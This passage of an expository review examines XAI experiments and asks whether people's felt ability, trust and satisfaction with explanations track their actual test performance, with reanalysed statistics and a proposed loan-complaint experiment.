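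The table gives the *p*-values from both experiments. Those for the ratings compare all the groups that gave them.

| Comparison | Chess | Pension |
|---|---|---|
| Test: actionable against placebic | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| Test: actionable against no explanation | Not significant | 0.073 |
| Rating: the practice prepared me | 0.504 | 0.099 |
| Rating: satisfied with the agent | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| Rating: the explanations helped | 0.213 | 0.091 |

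The chess and pension experiments share no data and used different tasks and recruitment platforms. The pension paper cites the chess study as earlier work. But the same team ran both, with the same three groups and similar rating statements, so the pension experiment is not an independent replication.

The flat ratings in the chess experiment prove little by themselves. Only 96 people gave them, and with about 33 in each explanation group, the study would have missed a difference of 0.4 standard deviations more often than not. The pension experiment allows a better check. Its published averages imply that actionable explanations improved test performance by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with placebic ones. The formula for comparing two effects then gives these rough results:

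| Rating | Effect on the rating | Gap to the effect on the test | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agent | 0.04 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| The practice prepared me | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| The explanations helped | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.4 |

Actionable explanations improved performance more than they improved satisfaction with the agent. It is less certain that they improved performance more than they improved people's sense of being prepared. Of the three ratings, that one is closest to perceived enabledness, since it included the statement "I was well equipped to tackle the test section". The experiment is therefore good evidence against using satisfaction to judge explanations, but only suggestive evidence that people became more able without feeling more able.

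Individuals who felt better prepared also tended to have lower test error (a correlation of −0.39). If both measures are roughly normally distributed, about 63% of the people who felt better prepared than average also did better than average. Satisfaction with the agent was almost uncorrelated with test error (−0.07). However, people gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error after every answer, so they may have based the ratings on their results.

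An older experiment found better decisions alongside lower ratings. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (2023), Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues sent 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified pictures of mushrooms. Some people saw explanations, which marked the parts of a picture that had influenced the app and showed similar examples. These people made better decisions about which mushrooms to pick, and their trust in the app was more appropriate. A lesson on how the AI worked had no effect on performance.

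In the seminar slides *Effects of XAI on Perception, Trust, and Acceptance*, Herold (2023) also reports that people without explanations rated their trust and comprehension higher, and that people with higher trust were worse at classifying mushrooms. The researchers deliberately used a classifier that was right only 71% of the time, so very high trust was misplaced. The slides give no figures for these differences, and the published abstract mentions only the trust result, so the claim about comprehension is less well supported than the one about decisions. Neither the trust rating nor the comprehension rating measures how able people felt to tell a safe mushroom from a poisonous one.

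### Feeling and knowledge in the same people

The PatchLens experiment is unusual in measuring self-efficacy, self-rated comprehension and knowledge in the same 61 people. PatchLens lets people look inside a language model and change its computations, while the other tool in the experiment, Transformer Explainer, explains the model's components step by step. The self-ratings covered the same nine learning objectives as the 13 knowledge questions.

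| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 7.44 of 13 | 8.66 of 13 |
| Self-rated comprehension (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Change in general AI self-efficacy (1 to 5) | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

People scored higher on knowledge with Transformer Explainer and rated themselves slightly more favourably on both self-ratings with PatchLens, but none of these three differences was significant. The interval for the knowledge difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The interval for self-efficacy, adjusted for starting scores, runs from 0.05 points lower with PatchLens to 0.59 higher.

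Two non-significant differences in opposite directions can still differ significantly from each other. PatchLens users scored about 0.40 standard deviations lower on knowledge and 0.17 higher on self-rated comprehension. The two measures correlate at about 0.48, so the 0.57 gap between these differences has a *z* of about 2.2. This suggests that tested and self-rated comprehension diverged, but the result is not robust. When Lincroft and colleagues restore six excluded participants, the difference in knowledge scores shrinks to about half an answer. If the self-ratings stayed the same, *z* would fall to about 1.4.

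One question also put PatchLens users at a disadvantage, because all its answer options mentioned the model's "weights", a term their tutorial didn't teach. Some users may have understood the point and still got the question wrong.

People who rated their comprehension higher also tended to know more, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. But they rated their comprehension right after answering the knowledge questions, so they had a chance to notice what they didn't know.

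The ratings in this experiment could therefore help identify which learners need more teaching, but a researcher who used them to compare the tools would have favoured the one whose users scored lower.

Reading an explanation doesn't always make people feel they understand a system better. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, explanations of how a system chose recommendations for a group made no significant difference to tested understanding (*p* = 0.23) or self-rated understanding (*p* = 0.10).

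### More confidence with little more accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) report the clearest recent case of the opposite pattern. They showed 28 participants a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question and rated their confidence. For example, the original might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the new version might ask about a sports car. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

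Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. The human results therefore give little support to Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people anticipate what the model will do.

Confidence in a prediction comes close to perceived enabledness, as in the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues. The weakness is that the explanations always came second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice or a second look at the question. A comparison group that went through both phases without explanations would show how much.

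Participants' written reasons show how an explanation can mislead. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, although the explanation didn't settle that. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail leading people to abandon a correct prediction.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, make a broader claim that is harder to support. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from an AI, half of them wrong. People had to judge whether each answer was correct. The researchers conclude that explanations arguing for an answer, and the model's own step-by-step reasoning, persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The published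 accuracy figures imply these rates of acceptance:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

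When people saw either a one-sided argument or the model's reasoning, they accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 to 5 points more of the wrong ones. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, a change of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have been somewhat informative as well as persuasive. Arguments on both sides look most promising, since people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. People rated the model's reasoning and summaries of it as the least helpful for seeing how the model had reached its answer, but they judged answers as accurately with the full reasoning as with any other format.

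Before chatbots became common, researchers knew that ratings can favour the worse explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. The 65 people who got explanations saw two kinds: a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, and photographs of four meals it had identified as similar.

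When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time if it showed similar meals and 48% if it listed ingredients (*p* = 0.01). This advantage appeared only when the AI was wrong, and accuracy over all the meals didn't differ significantly. Yet 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the recommendations were about the same for both AIs, so the ratings didn't reflect the advantage of similar meals.

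Ratings and performance were both higher with explanations than without them, however. People who saw explanations rated their understanding of the AI at 3.84 out of 5 on average and answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 3.67 and 68% for the 19 people who saw only recommendations. The evidence that both were higher is weaker than the published *p*-values suggest, because the analysis treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

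Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would say instead of judging the meals, and 62% preferred the similar meals. Ratings collected while people study an AI may therefore not apply when they have to make a decision.

These experiments measured trust and preference, not whether people felt able to act. Buçinca and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Green and Chen, who found that people who were more confident in their own performance tended to perform worse.

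### Why people misjudge what they can do

Fluency is one likely cause, because people take text that is easy to read as a sign that they have understood it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research in which learners were overconfident about material that felt fluent. It warns that smooth conversations and immediate answers may earn an AI tutor high ratings while removing the struggle that helps students learn. A related error is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. They tend to notice the error when they have to explain the mechanism.

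Fluency alone can't explain why explanations raise confidence, though. The placebic explanations in the pension experiment were easy to read, but people who got them felt no better prepared than people who got none (*p* = 0.607). An explanation may need to seem informative as well as easy to read before it raises confidence.

Effort can mislead people in a similar way. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists demanding and saved themselves work by accepting the AI's recommendation. People may also have taken the lists' greater complexity as a sign of competence. People in the prediction experiment did rate the ingredient lists as more demanding, but nobody measured effort among the people who judged the meals.

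PatchLens users reported less mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (a median of 7 against 8 out of 10) and rated their comprehension slightly higher, but they answered fewer questions correctly. Perhaps they mistook an easier session for better learning. However, the tools differed in many other ways, and the difference in knowledge is uncertain.

A third cause of disagreement is that people can lose confidence while learning something useful. Before the main PatchLens study, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students investigated a language model with research tools. Nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behaviour with their own prompts. Yet some became less confident that they could explain how such models produce text, and one wrote, "I am now more aware of how confused I am". The researchers interpret this as better calibration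 rather than a loss of understanding. However, the students whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start, and very high ratings tend to fall when measured again anyway.

A fall in perceived enabledness can be a good result if explanations make people aware of limits. The mushroom hunters may have trusted the app less because the explanations showed them where it went wrong. Xuan and colleagues call an explanation "leaky" when people can't interpret it correctly without knowing hidden details about how it was made. An applicant who learns that her list of factors doesn't show what to change may feel less able to act, but she is less likely to waste a year on the wrong factor.

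Feedback helps correct such errors, but explanations often come without it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites reviews that attribute shallow self-evaluation partly to a lack of feedback and a poor understanding of what AI can't do. In the pension experiment, people who saw their errors had a reasonable sense of how well the practice had prepared them. Ben gets no such feedback when he reads his sentence, and he finds out whether he drew the right conclusion only when the bank decides on his next application, perhaps a year later.

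Help from an AI makes feedback harder to interpret. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with a language model's help. They scored about 3 points above a comparison norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which describes the experiment, argues that output in such cases differs from the person's own competence, since part of the competence belongs to the system. A person who judges her ability by a good result may give herself credit for the AI's share. In the chess experiment, people with placebic explanations scored highest during practice, when the program corrected their wrong moves. Their average score fell by 21% once that help was gone.

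None of these experiments isolated a single cause. A study of fluency could give two groups the same facts, written clearly for one and clumsily for the other, and check that both groups had learned them. If the clear version raised felt ability but not test scores, fluency would be responsible. A similar study could show only one group the results of a few practice decisions before both groups rate themselves.

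### Why the feeling is still worth measuring

If perceived enabledness is such an uncertain guide to ability, researchers might seem better off with tests alone. The main argument for measuring it is that people outside a laboratory can choose not to act. The number of people who benefit from a notice is

people who receive it × share who try × share of those who succeed

Suppose a bank sends one of two notices to 1,000 refused applicants. All the figures are invented.

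| | Share who try | Success rate among those who try | Successes | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice A | 30% | 60% | 180 | 120 |
| Notice B | 50% | 50% | 250 | 250 |

A test of enabledness would favour Notice A, but Notice B would lead to more approved loans because more people act on it. Notice B would also lead to more than twice as many failed attempts, so encouraging people does not always help them. The bank would need to know both shares to choose between the notices.

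Most experiments can't measure the share of people who would try to act, because researchers ask every participant to do so. In the pension experiment, for instance, participants couldn't skip a scenario that seemed too difficult. Test scores from such experiments overstate what an explanation achieves if many people in real life would give up before trying.

Buçinca and colleagues criticise ratings but still want them to complement performance measures. They write that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations. The theory of planned behaviour, which Carolus and colleagues use to justify their questionnaire, makes the stronger claim that people's belief in their own ability directly influences what they do.

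The evidence from explanation studies is much thinner than the theory. Truss and colleagues found that AI-written texts seemed to raise trust by raising participants' sense of understanding. That suggests one feeling can affect another, but participants rated both on the same pages and never had to act. The texts also raised perceived understanding most among people with less exposure to XAI, who are probably the least able to tell whether that feeling is justified.

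PatchLens comes closer to a test because people could choose what to try. Its users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while users of Transformer Explainer wrote one. Self-efficacy differed by only about a quarter of a point, which is unlikely to explain such a large difference in behaviour.

A more obvious explanation is that PatchLens needs a prompt before it can show anything, and each unit of its tutorial suggested that learners try one of their own. Many people reused the form of a question they had just seen. For example, the tutorial asked about a favourite colour to show that a model can't remember an earlier chat, and one person tried the same thing with a favourite pet. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that whether learners explore depends more on what a tool has shown them how to ask than on what it permits. For loan applicants, a sample letter of complaint might therefore help more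 than a notice that makes them feel capable.

This doesn't refute the argument for measuring felt ability. The self-efficacy scale covered AI in general, and writing a prompt is quick and carries little risk. People's doubts about their ability probably matter more when an attempt takes weeks or could end in another refusal.

A better test would use refused applicants in a realistic simulation. The researchers would give everyone the same explanation, then a few practice cases without any teaching. Half the participants would get easy cases and half hard ones, so that the first group felt more able. After rating their perceived enabledness, participants could either file a complaint or leave with a guaranteed payment. Filing would take 20 minutes and earn a bonus, larger than the guaranteed payment, if the complaint was justified. Everyone would then take a short test to check that the practice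 had not changed their actual ability.

If more people in the group with easy cases complained, felt ability would have influenced whether they tried, and researchers would have good reason to report it alongside test scores. The success rate would show whether the extra complaints were worth making. If both groups complained equally often despite clearly different ratings, researchers would lose their main reason for treating perceived enabledness as a separate outcome.
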